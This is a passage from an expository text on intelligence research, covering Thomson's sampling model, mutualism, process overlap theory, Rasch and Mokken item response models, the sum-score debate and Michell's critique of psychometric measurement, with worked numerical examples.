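Tredoux (2025), commenting on the dispute between Thomson and Spearman, objects that the sampling model already contains the general factor. Each bond can contribute to any test, so each is a small piece of general ability, and Thomson only replaced one g with "a gaggle of little gs". Thomson also assumed that some tests use a larger share of the bonds than others. These shares act as factor loadings, and the model does not explain why vocabulary should use 64 per cent of the bonds.

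The first part of this is right, as the dice formula shows. If we add up the strengths of all 1,000 processes in each person, vocabulary correlates with this total at 640 / √(640 × 1,000) = .80, and arithmetic at .70, which are their loadings on g. Among people with the same total, the tests would on average not correlate, so the total behaves as Spearman's g should.

But a total of a thousand independent processes is very different from a single process. Two people with the same total may be strong in almost entirely different processes. Nobody could find the total in one place in the brain, and a drug or a lesson that strengthened one process would hardly change it. Thomson said in 1949 that anyone who took him to mean only that g was composite had misunderstood him, and that he meant the causes behind it were "an inextricable tangle".

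Tredoux has a better case against the sampling model as an account of thinking. Hard problems usually need several steps in the right order. If the processes are independent and their contributions simply add up, nothing in the model puts the steps in order, stops all the processes from working on the same part of the problem, or fits the partial answers together. Thomson denied that the bonds had to add up so simply, but his model is structural and he did not supply a theory of how the processes work together.

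Arthur Jensen, an American psychologist and a leading defender of g, joined Eysenck in raising objections based on evidence. Some very narrow tests load highly on g, although a narrow test should use few processes. Tests that look unrelated, such as scanning a display and scanning one's memory, can correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and leaves the rest intact, but damage anywhere should lower every score a little if every test drew at random on the whole mind.

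The objection from brain damage is strong against *random* selection but weaker against the idea that tests overlap, because the processes for words could sit close together in the brain and still include some that other tests need. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) doubt that the surprising correlations are robust. They also think some overlap is inevitable, since it is probably impossible to make a test that measures only one thing.

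### Abilities that help each other grow

In the sampling model, the correlations come from the tests, and they would disappear if you could measure each process separately. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposes instead that the abilities themselves become correlated as a child grows up. Its mathematics comes from ecology. If you measured the water, plants and fish of several lakes, you might find that some lakes do better on every measure. A biologist would ask whether the water, plants and fish affect each other before looking for a general lake factor.

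Abilities may affect each other too. A child with a better short-term memory can develop better strategies for solving problems, and with better strategies the child uses memory more efficiently. The group called this mutualism, the biologists' word for two species that benefit each other. For two abilities, the growth of the first is

dx₁/dt = a₁x₁(1 − x₁/K₁) + a₁M₁₂x₁x₂/K₁

Here x₁ and x₂ are the current levels of the abilities, and a₁ sets how fast the first one grows. K₁ is its resource, the level it would reach on its own, which might depend on the neurons available for it. M₁₂ is the coupling, or how strongly the second ability boosts the first. The first term gives an S-shaped curve that flattens out at K₁. The second term adds growth in proportion to the second ability. The second ability has an equation of the same form, and each additional ability adds a term.

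Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. If you divide by a₁x₁ and multiply by K₁, you are left with K₁ − x₁ + M₁₂x₂ = 0. The adult levels, with the same coupling c in both directions, are therefore

x₁ = K₁ + cx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + cx₁

Putting each equation into the other gives

x₁ = (K₁ + cK₂) / (1 − c²) and x₂ = (K₂ + cK₁) / (1 − c²)

Both adult abilities now depend on both resources. Suppose the resources are completely independent, and measure them in standard deviations from the average. The denominators are the same for everybody, so they do not affect the correlation. When you multiply the two numerators and average over people, K₁² contributes c, K₂² contributes another c, and the terms with K₁K₂ average out to zero, which makes 2c. The average square of either numerator is 1 + c². The correlation is therefore

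r = 2c / (1 + c²)

With a coupling of .3, the correlation is .6 / 1.09 = .55. A psychologist who tested adults on these two abilities would find that they correlate about as strongly as many real tests do, and would be wrong to infer a common cause.

With more abilities, much weaker help between them is enough to produce sizable correlations. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities, independent resources and a coupling of .05 between every pair. Two abilities on their own with this coupling would correlate at .10, but the 16 abilities correlated at about .5 because each one also helped the others indirectly. A one-factor model fitted the data well, and every ability loaded highly on the factor.

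This result is sensitive to how strongly the abilities are coupled. If all 16 abilities help each other equally, the correlation between them is .26 for a coupling of .04, .51 for .05 and .87 for .06. Above about .067 the abilities grow without limit. To produce the moderate correlations that testers find, the total help each ability receives has to fall within a fairly narrow range, and the model does not explain why the total would fall there. The couplings need not be equal. In other simulations, the correlations remained positive even when some couplings were zero or slightly negative.

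Uneven couplings also produce the narrower factors that Thurstone and Carroll found. The group divided the 16 abilities into four sets of four, with couplings of .08 within a set and .02 between sets. Models with one, two or three factors did not fit the simulated data. A model with four factors and a general factor above them fitted well, although the simulation contained no general ability and no common resource.

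### The same numbers from two models

For some choices of coupling, no amount of data on adults' scores could show which model is right. If every pair of abilities has the same coupling, every pair of tests has the same correlation, and a factor model in which all the tests have the same loading gives exactly the same correlations. For example, a correlation of .51 between every pair of tests fits both a coupling of .05 among 16 abilities and a single common cause on which each test loads .71. Statisticians call two such models equivalent. Rotated factors, like the verbal and spatial ones in Thurstone's problem, are also equivalent, but there the choice is between two sets of latent variables, whereas the coupling model has none.

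Some mutualism models, such as one in which each ability helps only the next in a circle, have no equivalent factor model. In such cases, researchers could in principle use correlations to tell the two kinds of model apart.

The two models also give different reasons why one person outscores another. If g is a common cause, two people who score high on everything do so for the same reason. Under mutualism, one may have begun with exceptional resources for memory, another with exceptional resources for language, and a third with no weak spot. Because abilities strengthen each other, these advantages then spread to the rest. A well-fitting factor model therefore cannot support the claim that two people with the same IQ have the same ability.

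Mutualism also changes what a high loading means. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated one case in which a particular ability strongly improved all the others, and another in which all the others strongly improved it. That ability had the highest loading in both cases. This may help explain why vocabulary tests tend to have such high loadings. Vocabulary may improve the rest of the mind, or nearly every other ability may improve vocabulary.

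### Errors and bottlenecks

Mutualism doesn't specify which abilities there are or what a person does when answering a question. Kovacs and Conway try to specify both in *Process Overlap Theory* (2016). They begin by distinguishing two statements about an imaginary John. The first is that if he does better than most people on vocabulary, he will probably also do better on mentally rotating shapes. The second is that he used his general intelligence to answer both kinds of question. The correlations support the first statement but are not evidence for or against the second. Kovacs and Conway remark that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities but no g, because g describes differences between people.

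Jensen agreed that g is not a mental process, but he thought it was some property that all mental processes share, such as speed. Kovacs and Conway think the evidence for that is too weak, because measures of very simple tasks rarely correlate above .30 with IQ. Tests of working memory, which require people to hold information in mind while doing something else with it, have correlations with IQ as high as .80.

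According to their theory, each question requires both processes specific to one kind of content, such as words or shapes, and executive processes, which keep a goal in mind, direct attention, and hold back a tempting wrong answer. All tests correlate because they all draw on executive processes. Tests with similar content correlate more because they also share the processes specific to that content.

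One example is a number series that starts 2, 4, 8, with a choice of 9, 12, 14 or 20 for the next number. The obvious answer, 16, is not there, so you have to put it aside and find another rule, such as steps that grow by two each time, which gives 14. Testers classify this as numerical reasoning, but much of the difficulty is in giving up 16. A puzzle with abstract shapes can be hard for the same reason, and the two tests then correlate even though one uses numbers and the other uses shapes.

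The overlap in this theory works differently from Thomson's. His processes add up, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. Kovacs and Conway allow that within one kind of content, but a person has to succeed on the executive part of a question *and* on the verbal part. If the chances of succeeding on the parts are P₁, P₂ and so on, the chance of a right answer is

P = P₁ × P₂ × …

A person's chance of success on each part of a question depends on their level on the relevant processes and on how much the question demands of them. Suppose a verbal question also has an executive part, and a person must succeed on both parts to get it right. Eva has a .95 chance on the verbal part and Tom has .80. If both have a .90 chance on the executive part, Eva gets the question right 86 per cent of the time and Tom 72 per cent. If both have only a .30 chance, Eva gets it right about 29 per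 cent of the time and Tom 24 per cent. The executive processes then act as a bottleneck, and Eva's larger vocabulary hardly helps her because most of her errors happen at the executive part.

The theory implies that tests should correlate more strongly in groups with weaker executive processes, because the same bottleneck causes errors on all the tests. Some researchers have found stronger correlations among people with low IQs, but van der Maas and colleagues noted that others have not, so this result gives the theory only limited support.

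Experiments on goal neglect support the idea of the bottleneck more directly. The psychologist John Duncan and his colleagues showed people two streams of letters and digits side by side and asked them to read out the letters in one stream and ignore everything else. Near the end of each trial, a plus or minus sign indicated which side to watch from then on. People who scored above average on the Cattell Culture Fair Test almost never ignored the sign. Those more than one standard deviation below average almost always did, although they could repeat the instruction correctly afterwards.

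Duncan's group then found that people neglected the sign more often when the instructions were longer and more complicated, even if the task itself stayed the same. Adding more letters or numbers to watch made no difference. The limit seems to be how many rules people can keep active while they work, which is a plausible reason for errors on many tests. This explanation describes mental steps, so it is the beginning of a process theory.

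If one executive process were necessary for every question on every test, it would be a general cause of the scores, and Spearman would have been right that such a cause exists, though not about what to call it. In process overlap theory, Kovacs and Conway avoid this conclusion by proposing several independent executive processes, with different questions requiring different combinations. They have some evidence, since different working memory tests predict reasoning partly independently of each other. But they don't list the processes or give a rule for determining which ones a question requires, so a researcher who finds that two tests correlate can always conclude that they share some executive process.

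### Trying to tell the accounts apart

Kovacs and Conway quote a 2009 comparison of Spearman's and Thomson's models, which concluded that "there is no statistical means of distinguishing between the two". That holds for the correlations between test scores, so researchers have looked at other evidence, including brain damage, development, genetics and better-fitting networks.

Damage to one part of the brain can impair spatial ability and spare language, and damage elsewhere can do the reverse. Kovacs and Conway take this as strong evidence against a single ability that people use for everything. A defender of g can reply that the damage affects only the narrower abilities, and Kovacs and Conway concede that the same reply works for the differences between men's and women's average profiles. They think it works less well for damage to the frontal lobes, which often harms reasoning about new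 problems while leaving knowledge intact. In one study of patients, damage to certain frontal and parietal areas was associated with 6.5 times the IQ loss associated with the same amount of damage elsewhere in the brain. This fits an executive bottleneck, but it also fits the view that g is located in those areas, if g is the same thing as fluid reasoning.

Evidence from early childhood does not decide between mutualism and g as clearly as it first seemed to. Under mutualism, adults' levels do not depend on how children start or how fast they first grow. Scores in the first three years should therefore be poor predictors of adult scores, and a classic study from 1949 found almost no correlation between them. But van der Maas and colleagues found that stability rises with age in the same way when correlated resources, which amount to a g, replace the couplings. Gilles Gignac, a critic of mutualism,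 argued that the general factor is already stable at age three, when under mutualism it should still be forming. Van der Maas and colleagues replied that his main premise was wrong. In the original simulations, the general factor also forms very early and then hardly changes if the coupling is .065 instead of .05.

Studies that follow people over time can better distinguish between these explanations. Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested the vocabulary and reasoning of the same teenagers and young adults twice. They reported in 2017 that people with larger vocabularies later gained more in reasoning, and that better reasoners later gained more vocabulary. A model in which each ability improves the other fitted these changes better than a model with a single general factor, and in 2019 they found much the same in young children. Mutualism requires this pattern, and a common cause would not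 obviously produce it. But nobody had randomly assigned children to have larger vocabularies, so something else, such as parents who read with their children or a good school, might raise vocabulary first and reasoning later.

Genetic evidence helps less than many people expect. Twin studies put the heritability of mental tests, the share of differences between people that goes with genetic differences, at .5 to .8. But a sum of unrelated things can be heritable. *g, a Statistical Myth* gives the example of adding a person's height to the level of fat in their blood. The total is meaningless, but it is heritable because both parts are. In the mutualism model, separate genetic influences on each resource are enough to make the general factor highly heritable.

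Mutualism has some difficulty explaining Jensen's finding that tests with higher loadings on g also tend to be more heritable. The two correlated above .5 in several data sets. Van der Maas's group could reproduce this pattern only by letting the genetic influences on different resources correlate slightly, at up to about .09, and they admitted that correlated resources undermine the idea behind their model. Mutualism may therefore need a small common influence, genetic or otherwise, in addition to the couplings.

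The other approach is to compare how well the models fit scores from a real battery. In 2017 van der Maas and colleagues fitted three models to data from the third edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. One had several factors, another added a general factor above them, and the third was a network in which subtests connect directly to each other. The network fitted best, but the researchers had removed the connections that were not statistically significant in the same data, which gave it an advantage. To show that networks describe the battery better, they would have to fix the connections first and then test the model on a new sample. Even then, a link between two subtests might mean that one ability helps the other or that both tests use the same process.

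An experiment would be more informative. Suppose a programme permanently raises the resource behind one ability. If a single common cause explains the correlations, the other abilities should not change. In the sampling model, other tests should improve immediately, to the extent that they use the same processes. Under mutualism, they should improve gradually. With 16 abilities coupled at .05, each of the other 15 should eventually rise by about a sixth as much as the one the programme targeted.

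A training course may raise a child's level in an ability without changing the resource. In the mutualism model, the ability would then drift back after the course ended, along with any gains in other abilities. Fading benefits would therefore not refute the model, but a large, lasting gain in one ability with no gain in any other would count against it. Van der Maas and colleagues wrote that finding a single variable that correlates perfectly with g would also count against their model. Researchers have looked for one among measures of reaction time, brain size and the brain's energy use, and have found only partial correlations.

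These accounts are compatible, since tests could overlap while abilities strengthen each other and an influence such as health or schooling affects all the abilities. In 2017 van der Maas and colleagues combined mutualism, overlapping tests, central abilities such as working memory, and environmental effects in one model. This model is probably closer to the truth than any of its parts, but it is harder to refute, because some mixture of the four could produce almost any set of positive correlations.

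### Is IQ an effect or an index?

What kind of thing an IQ is depends on which of these accounts is right. If you read ten cheap thermometers side by side in many rooms, the readings correlate, and a factor analysis would find one factor, the temperature, which causes them all. Psychologists call this a *reflective* model, because the scores reflect an underlying cause. In a *formative* model, the scores make up the thing being measured. For example, a share index rises because share prices rise, and the index does not cause any of those prices to rise. Health is similar, if you think of it as a summary of how well the heart, lungs and other organs work.

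The reflective model is right for g if g is a common cause, but if the correlations come from mutualism or sampling, g is an index. Thomson wrote in 1950 that his quarrel with the factor analysts would disappear if they admitted that factors might be no more real than an index of the cost of living. According to Tredoux, he dropped the passage from the next edition of his book.

In 2014 van der Maas and colleagues worked out what follows if an intelligence score is an index. In a reflective model, you can replace one good test with another, as you can a thermometer, and still measure the same thing. With an index, a new set of tests gives you a new index, even if the two correlate closely. No selection of tests is the true one, so testers should choose whichever serves their purpose, such as predicting success at school or work. For that purpose, they could even count the books a person owns.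 Searching for the gene or the brain area for g would be as pointless as searching for the gene for health. Such a search might still succeed for a component such as working memory, which could well be a real cause of scores.

They concluded that on this reading Boring had been right, and that intelligence "is whatever IQ-tests measure. Seriously." They presented the argument as conditional on mutualism or something like it being true, which the evidence has not established. The argument also goes further than the idea of an index requires. A share index made up only of airlines would be a bad index of the stock market, and we can say so because we know what the market is, apart from any index of it. Similarly, a battery with only vocabulary tests would be a bad index of mental ability. To judge an index, testers need a definition of what it should cover, but not a process theory of how the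 parts work.

Johnson and colleagues found that the general factors of three test batteries correlated at .99 or more. A common cause would explain this, but so would the other accounts. If each test draws on a large pool of processes, any varied battery estimates the total strength of the same pool. If abilities help each other, each test score partly reflects many abilities that the test does not directly measure. An index can therefore be well defined, and fairly independent of which tests go into it, even if it causes nothing and so cannot explain the scores it summarises.

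Kovacs and Conway treat g as an index but regard the specific abilities below it, such as verbal or spatial ability, as real causes of scores on the tests that measure them. Their later paper *What Is IQ?* (2019) describes IQ as an index of specific abilities. On this view, weak verbal ability could explain a low score on a vocabulary test, but low IQ could not. The original problem remains for the specific abilities, because the correlations between several verbal tests could also come from overlap or from mutual help, which produced the four sets of abilities in the mutualism simulations.

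## What answers to single questions show: item response models

Two children who each get 12 out of 20 on a vocabulary test may have got different questions right. A correlation between test scores ignores this information, but an item response model uses it. The model gives the probability that a person answers a particular question correctly, based on the person's level on a latent variable and on features of the question, such as its difficulty. Since the 1980s these models have largely displaced older methods among specialists in psychometrics, the statistics of mental testing. They are structural models, not process theories, but a theorem about them partly explains why counting right answers works as well as it does.

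### The chance of a right answer

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest of the widely used models in 1960:

P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

P is the probability of a right answer, θ is the person's level, δ is the difficulty of the question, and e is about 2.72. Levels and difficulties are on the same scale. If a person's level equals the question's difficulty, P is one half. P is 2.72 / 3.72 = .73 for someone one unit above the difficulty, .88 for someone two units above, and .27 for someone one unit below. Plotted against the person's level, P makes an S-shaped curve. Every question has the same curve, moved left if it is easy and right if it is hard.

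The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The odds are e^(θ − δ), so one more unit of θ multiplies the odds by about 2.72 on every question.

If this model is correct, knowing which questions a person got right adds nothing to what the total shows about the person's level. Suppose a test has one question of difficulty 0 and one of difficulty 1, and somebody gets exactly one of them right. The person's odds on the easier question are 2.72 times the odds on the harder one, so the right answer was on the easier question with probability 2.72 / 3.72 = .73, whatever the person's level. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, recount that the psychometrician Gerhard Fischer also proved a converse. He required that the total contain all the information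 about the person's level, added a few general conditions, and derived Rasch's formula.

Real answers rarely fit the formula well, partly because some questions separate people more sharply than others. The two-parameter model therefore gives each question a slope, a:

P = e^(a(θ − δ)) / (1 + e^(a(θ − δ)))

On a question with a slope of 2, a person one unit above the difficulty has a .88 chance of success and a person one unit below has .12. With a slope of .5, the chances are .62 and .38. A right answer to the steeper question is stronger evidence of a high level, so it now matters which questions a person got right. A three-parameter version also allows for lucky guesses.

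Answers can contradict these models. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, imagine a question that leads some of the more intelligent people to look for a more complicated answer than the tester intended. Such a question could be harder than another for bright people but easier for everyone else. The two questions' curves would then cross, which Rasch's model does not allow.

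### Three weaker assumptions

Rasch's S-shaped curve is a strong assumption for a field without an agreed theory. Sijtsma and van der Ark (2021), in *Advances in nonparametric item response theory for scale construction in quality-of-life research*, doubt that any theory about the content of a test predicts that the curves are S-shaped or run parallel. In 1971 the Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken proposed a model that does without the formula. It is called the monotone homogeneity model, and Koopman, Zijlstra and van der Ark (2025), in *Assumptions and Properties of Two-Level Nonparametric Item Response Theory Models*, list its assumptions:

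1. All the questions depend on a single latent variable.
2. Among people at the same level of that variable, the answers to different questions are independent.
3. The chance of a right answer never falls as the level rises.

Independence fails if, for example, two questions are about the same paragraph and some people misread it, or if one question gives away the answer to another. The one-, two- and three-parameter models are special cases of Mokken's, so if his model does not fit a set of answers, neither do they.

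Researchers can't observe the latent variable, but they can check consequences of the assumptions. No two questions should correlate negatively. If you group people by how many of the *other* questions they got right, the share who get a given question right should not fall as that number rises. Terman's rule for keeping tasks was a rough version of this check.

Sijtsma and van der Ark applied such checks to a questionnaire about climbing stairs that 759 people with leg disorders had filled in. Its 15 statements included "I go up the stairs but it takes longer". The statements formed a reasonable single scale, although four of the curves had small dips. Some pairs of statements also broke the independence assumption, such as those about using a walking aid on the way up and on the way down. As with factor models, this fit does not imply a single cause, since a bad knee, a weak heart or poor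 balance can each make stairs difficult.

### Why counting right answers works

In 1988 the psychometrician D. A. Grayson proved that, under Mokken's three assumptions, people with a higher sum score (the number of right answers) on a test where every answer is either right or wrong are on average at least as high on the latent variable. More generally, the share of people above any given level of the latent variable never falls as the sum score rises.

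For example, suppose 1,000 people are at a lower level and 1,000 at a higher one, and all of them answer three questions. On question A, the lower group has a .1 chance of success and the higher group .9. On each of questions B and C, the chances are .4 and .6. Because the answers are independent within each group, you can multiply the chances. For example, a person in the lower group gets everything wrong with a probability of .9 × .6 × .6 = .324. The expected numbers are:

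| Right answers | Lower level | Higher level | Share at the higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 324 | 16 | 5% |
| 1 | 468 | 192 | 29% |
| 2 | 192 | 468 | 71% |
| 3 | 16 | 324 | 95% |

The share of people at the higher level rises with the sum score. Grayson's theorem guarantees that this share will not fall as the score rises, even with other chances of a correct answer, as long as the higher group does at least as well as the lower one on every question.

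The theorem is about groups of people with the same score, so applying it to individuals can be misleading. If you pick one person with one right answer and one with two, the person with the lower score is at the higher level about 8 per cent of the time. It also matters which questions a person got right. Of the 180 people who got only question A right, 144 are at the higher level, compared with only 36 of the 180 who got B and C right but A wrong. Someone who knows the questions' curves would therefore sometimes rank a person with one right answer above a person with two.

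The proof holds whatever the latent variable is. It could be reasoning, calmness in front of an examiner, as Lippmann suspected, or familiarity with the culture of the test makers, as Richardson and Norgate think. If one such variable accounts for the answers in the way Mokken assumed, then the number of correct answers ranks people on it, apart from chance. This is the best justification psychometricians have for ranking people by test scores without a theory of intelligence.

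For questions with partial marks, the guarantee is weaker. If you split people at any score, the higher-scoring group is on average at least as high on the latent variable as the lower-scoring group, but groups with neighbouring scores can be in the wrong order. In simulations by van der Ark, such errors were mostly small. For long tests, William Stout proved a result under weaker assumptions than those of Mokken's model. The curves of some questions may dip, provided that the average curve of the whole test rises. As the test gets longer, the ranking by sum score then approaches the ranking on the latent variable.

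### The dispute over the sum score

Some psychometricians still want to stop using the sum score. Daniel McNeish and Melissa Wolf argued in 2020 that anyone who adds up answers tacitly assumes a very restrictive model, in which all the questions reflect one factor to the same degree and with the same amount of error. Widaman and Revelle (2022), in *Thinking thrice about sum scores*, defended sum scores. Sijtsma and colleagues replied in 2024 that the restrictive model is sufficient but not necessary to justify the sum score, because Grayson's theorem requires much weaker assumptions.

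They also used simulated data, where each person's true level is known, to compare the sum score with a statistical estimate of the level from the two-parameter model. In many of the simulations the sum score correlated better with the true levels, often by a large margin when the questions' curves did not follow the assumed formula. When the estimate did better, it was never far ahead. This is probably because the estimate is better only if the researcher knows the curves. In the three-question example, giving extra weight to question A is a good idea, but a researcher who has to work out the curves from a few hundred people's answers may give the extra weight to the wrong question.

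Part of the dispute is about reliability. In classical test theory, the framework that preceded item response models, a score is the sum of a true score and an error, and reliability is the share of the differences in scores that comes from true scores. Psychologists usually estimate it with a coefficient called alpha:

alpha = J / (J − 1) × (1 − V / S)

where J is the number of questions, V is the sum of the variances of the single questions (the variance is the square of the standard deviation) and S is the variance of the sum score. In the example with three questions, V is .75 and S is .93, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − .75 / .93) = .29. The lower group expects .9 right answers and the higher group 2.1, which gives true scores a variance of .36. The reliability is therefore .36 / .93 = .39. Alpha is lower, as it must be whenever the errors on different questions are uncorrelated, so a tester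 can use it as a cautious estimate.

Sijtsma and colleagues pointed out that alpha does not exceed the reliability of a sum score even if the parts have nothing in common, such as somebody's blood pressure, driving speed, arithmetic score and anxiety score. Reliability therefore cannot show that a sum score measures a single attribute.

Their critics did not dispute the theorem. McNeish (2024), in *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, had "no major disagreements" with the content but worried about how researchers would use it, since many add up answers without checking that the total means anything. He added that a rank order is not always enough for comparing groups or tracking change. Mislevy (2024), in *Are Sum Scores a Great Accomplishment of Psychometrics or Intuitive Test Theory*, treated the question as one about reasoning from evidence.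 He thought that adding up answers belongs to an intuitive idea of testing, and that people, like "apes, frogs, and guppies", feel that more good things are better.

In their *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy*, Sijtsma and colleagues agreed that researchers should normally show that an item response model fits before they rely on the sum score. They also conceded that these models usually do not fit well when someone seriously tests the assumptions. This limits the theorem's practical use, although Mokken's model will fit more often than the others.

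Sijtsma and colleagues gave some practical reasons for keeping the count of correct answers as the score. People taking a test can understand that each question is worth one mark, but a statistical estimate gives the questions different weights that nobody announced beforehand. Parents who hear that their son's arithmetic score is −0.64 may misinterpret it. Most decisions based on tests also put people into only a few categories, such as pass and fail. However, Sijtsma and colleagues prefer item response models for tasks such as putting different versions of an exam on one scale, or choosing each question on a computer test according to the previous answers.

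The rejoinder ended with the claim that psychology has taken too little interest in developing theories of the attributes it measures, and that progress in psychometrics has been mostly technical. For measuring intelligence, this point matters more than the choice of score.

### When a test depends on several abilities

Grayson's theorem assumes one latent variable, but an IQ battery almost certainly depends on several. Ligtvoet (2025), in *Inferences of associated latent variables by the observable test scores*, extended the ordering to several latent variables. The extension assumes that answers are independent among people with the same level of every ability, and that more of any ability never lowers the chance of a right answer. It also assumes that the abilities are "associated", which means roughly that increases in some do not go with decreases in others. Under these assumptions,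 any score that never falls when somebody gets another question right, such as the sum score, is positively related to each ability.

The condition that the variables be associated holds in the hierarchies of Thurstone and Carroll, where abilities are positively correlated. It also holds in rival accounts of why tests correlate. Thomson's thousand unrelated processes satisfy it because independent variables count as associated. Abilities that start from independent resources and help each other grow also satisfy it. A ranking that is right on average is therefore not evidence for a general ability, because it would also occur without one.

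The guarantee is also much weaker than Grayson's. Suppose 16 per cent of people have IQs below 85, and 16 per cent are below some point on spatial ability. Ligtvoet's result implies that at least 2.6 per cent of people (.16 × .16) are in both groups, the figure you would expect if IQ and spatial ability were unrelated. The overlap in a real battery is surely larger, but researchers need data to find out how large. Ligtvoet describes a non-negative relation as the minimum for a test score to be useful, and notes that researchers can learn nothing else about the structure of the abilities from the score.

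Sijtsma and colleagues tried an even looser case, with no common variable. They simulated 500 people, each with a personal network of ten yes-or-no states that affect one another, like the connected abilities in mutualism. People with more states "on" at one moment again tended to have a higher expected number "on" in the long run. They called the result modest and speculative, but it suggests that a count can indicate a system's overall state even when no single variable causes the answers.

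### The distances between people

Ordering is much easier to justify than distance. Suppose three people stand at 0, 1 and 2 on the Rasch scale. You can replace every person's level θ with A = e^θ, and every question's difficulty δ with D = e^δ. The formula becomes

P = (A / D) / (1 + A / D)

and the three people now stand at 1, 2.72 and 7.39. On a question whose difficulty was 1 and is now 2.72, the person at the top had a chance of 2.72 / 3.72 = .73 on the old scale. On the new one, A / D is 7.39 / 2.72 = 2.72, so the chance is still .73. Every prediction for every person and question stays the same, so no set of answers, however large, can favour one scale over the other. But the people who used to be equally spaced now have gaps of 1.72 and 4.67 between them.

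The choice of scale can even reverse a comparison of averages. Suppose one pair of pupils are both at 1 on the Rasch scale, and another pair are at 0 and 1.8. The first pair has the higher average, 1 compared with 0.9. On the new scale, the first pair averages 2.72 and the second averages (1 + 6.05) / 2 = 3.52, so the second pair is ahead, although both scales fit the data equally well.

Some American school systems judge teachers by how much their pupils' scores rise. Ballou (2009) points out in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* that such methods require a gain from 15 to 20 to represent as much learning as a gain from 25 to 30. McNeish is therefore right that a rank order is not enough for measuring change. But replacing the sum score with an estimate from an item response model does not solve the problem, because the spacing of the estimates comes from the formula the researcher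 chose.

The American psychologist Susan Embretson accepted that psychological attributes have no natural scale but defended Rasch's scale on practical grounds. Each extra unit, anywhere on the scale, multiplies the odds of solving a question by the same factor, 2.72. If the model fits, this regularity is real, but it holds only for the questions in the test. Black's experiments, by contrast, connected the degrees on a thermometer to amounts of heat, which exist outside the thermometer. Embretson's argument also does not apply to IQ scores, which get their spacing from the bell curve that testers fit to the ranks.

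### Michell's objection

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell thinks there is a more basic problem than choosing between scales, because nobody has shown that levels of mental ability have distances between them. Army ranks are in order, but it makes no sense to ask whether a major is as far above a captain as a colonel is above a major. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, Michell (1997) describes what a quantity has besides order. The difference between two unequal lengths is itself a length, and lengths add up to the same total whichever comes first. So one length is always some number of times another, and measuring a length means finding that number.

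According to Michell, whether an attribute has this structure is a factual question, and the answer can be no. Establishing a quantitative science therefore involves the scientific task of showing that the attribute is a quantity and the instrumental task of building instruments to measure it. He thinks psychologists built the instruments without first doing the scientific task. Spearman's equation, which treats a score as the sum of a general and a specific part, assumes that g is a quantity, but Spearman never tested this.

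Michell blames S. S. Stevens's definition of measurement for hiding the omission. In 1940 a committee of British scientists reported on a loudness scale that Stevens, the psychologist who later revised Fechner's law, had helped construct. Some members objected that nobody had shown that sensations can be added. Six years later Stevens defined measurement as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rule". By that definition, numbering the players in a football team is measurement. In a European university's psychology library, Michell found 44 books that defined measurement. Of these, 39 used some version of Stevens's definition, and none came close to the traditional one.

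In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) called the field pathological because psychometricians accept a central hypothesis without testing it and do not notice the omission. He attributes this to psychologists' wish for the prestige and research money of the exact sciences. These motives are hard to establish, but his main criticism does not depend on them.

He also criticized users of item response models, even though they check whether their models fit. Test makers usually start with a large pool of questions and discard those that fit badly. If you try hard enough, he wrote, you can construct a test to fit any model. A good fit after this selection is weak evidence about the attribute, for much the same reason that Terman's selection of tasks could not show what the tasks had in common.

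Michell also described a paradox. Suppose testers removed all the chance influences on people's answers, such as tiredness and lapses of attention. Each person would then get every question up to a certain difficulty right and every harder one wrong. This pattern, called a Guttman scale, gives only the order of people and questions, not the distances between them. The distances in Rasch's model come from the *probabilities* of success, so better testing conditions would make them disappear. Michell compared this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star through a haze and finds that they vanish when the haze clears. The comparison is a good reason to ask for more evidence that the distances are real, though it isn't evidence that they aren't. Fechner also based his unit of sensation on the point at which people start making mistakes.

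### Trading ability against difficulty

In 1964, the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a way to get such evidence, called conjoint measurement. It uses the fact that a person's chance of success depends on both their ability and the easiness of the question, so nobody has to add abilities together directly, as you can with lengths. If ability and easiness combine by addition, a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other, and these trade-offs must be consistent.

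Here are the chances of success that Rasch's model gives for three groups at 0, 1 and 2 and three questions with difficulties of 2.5, 1 and −.5:

| | Hard question | Medium question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low group | .08 | .27 | .62 |
| Middle group | .18 | .50 | .82 |
| High group | .38 | .73 | .92 |

The low group does better on the medium question (.27) than the middle group does on the hard one (.18), so changing the question from hard to medium helps more than moving up from the low group to the middle group. The middle group does better on the easy question (.82) than the high group does on the medium one (.73), so changing from medium to easy helps more than moving up from middle to high. If the effects of ability and easiness add, then changing from hard to easy must help more than moving from low to high. The low group should therefore do better on the easy question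 than the high group does on the hard one, a condition called double cancellation, and it does (.62 against .38).

Now suppose that the low group had only a .35 chance of answering the easy question correctly and the high group had a .45 chance on the hard one. Better groups would still do better on every question, and every group would still find the same questions easier, so the results would still fit Mokken's model and a ranking of the groups. But because .35 is less than .45, no numbers assigned to the groups and questions could make ability and easiness add up, as Rasch's model requires.

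Double cancellation is the best known of a series of such conditions, which involve more and more groups and questions. Michell worked out that the informative comparisons are those between a more able person facing a harder question and a less able person facing an easier one, like all three comparisons in the example. The results of the other comparisons follow from the order alone, so a researcher who counts them as successes will overestimate the evidence for distances.

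Even if conjoint measurement succeeded completely, more than one scale would fit. If ability and easiness add on the scale where three people stand at 0, 1 and 2, they multiply on the scale where the same people stand at 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and conjoint measurement cannot choose between the two. It would show that the step from the first person to the second makes up for the same increase in difficulty as the step from the second to the third. By that standard the steps would be equivalent, so the second could not be, for example, four times the first. "Distance" would then have a meaning that does not depend on the S-shaped curve.

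### Tests with real answers, and the replies

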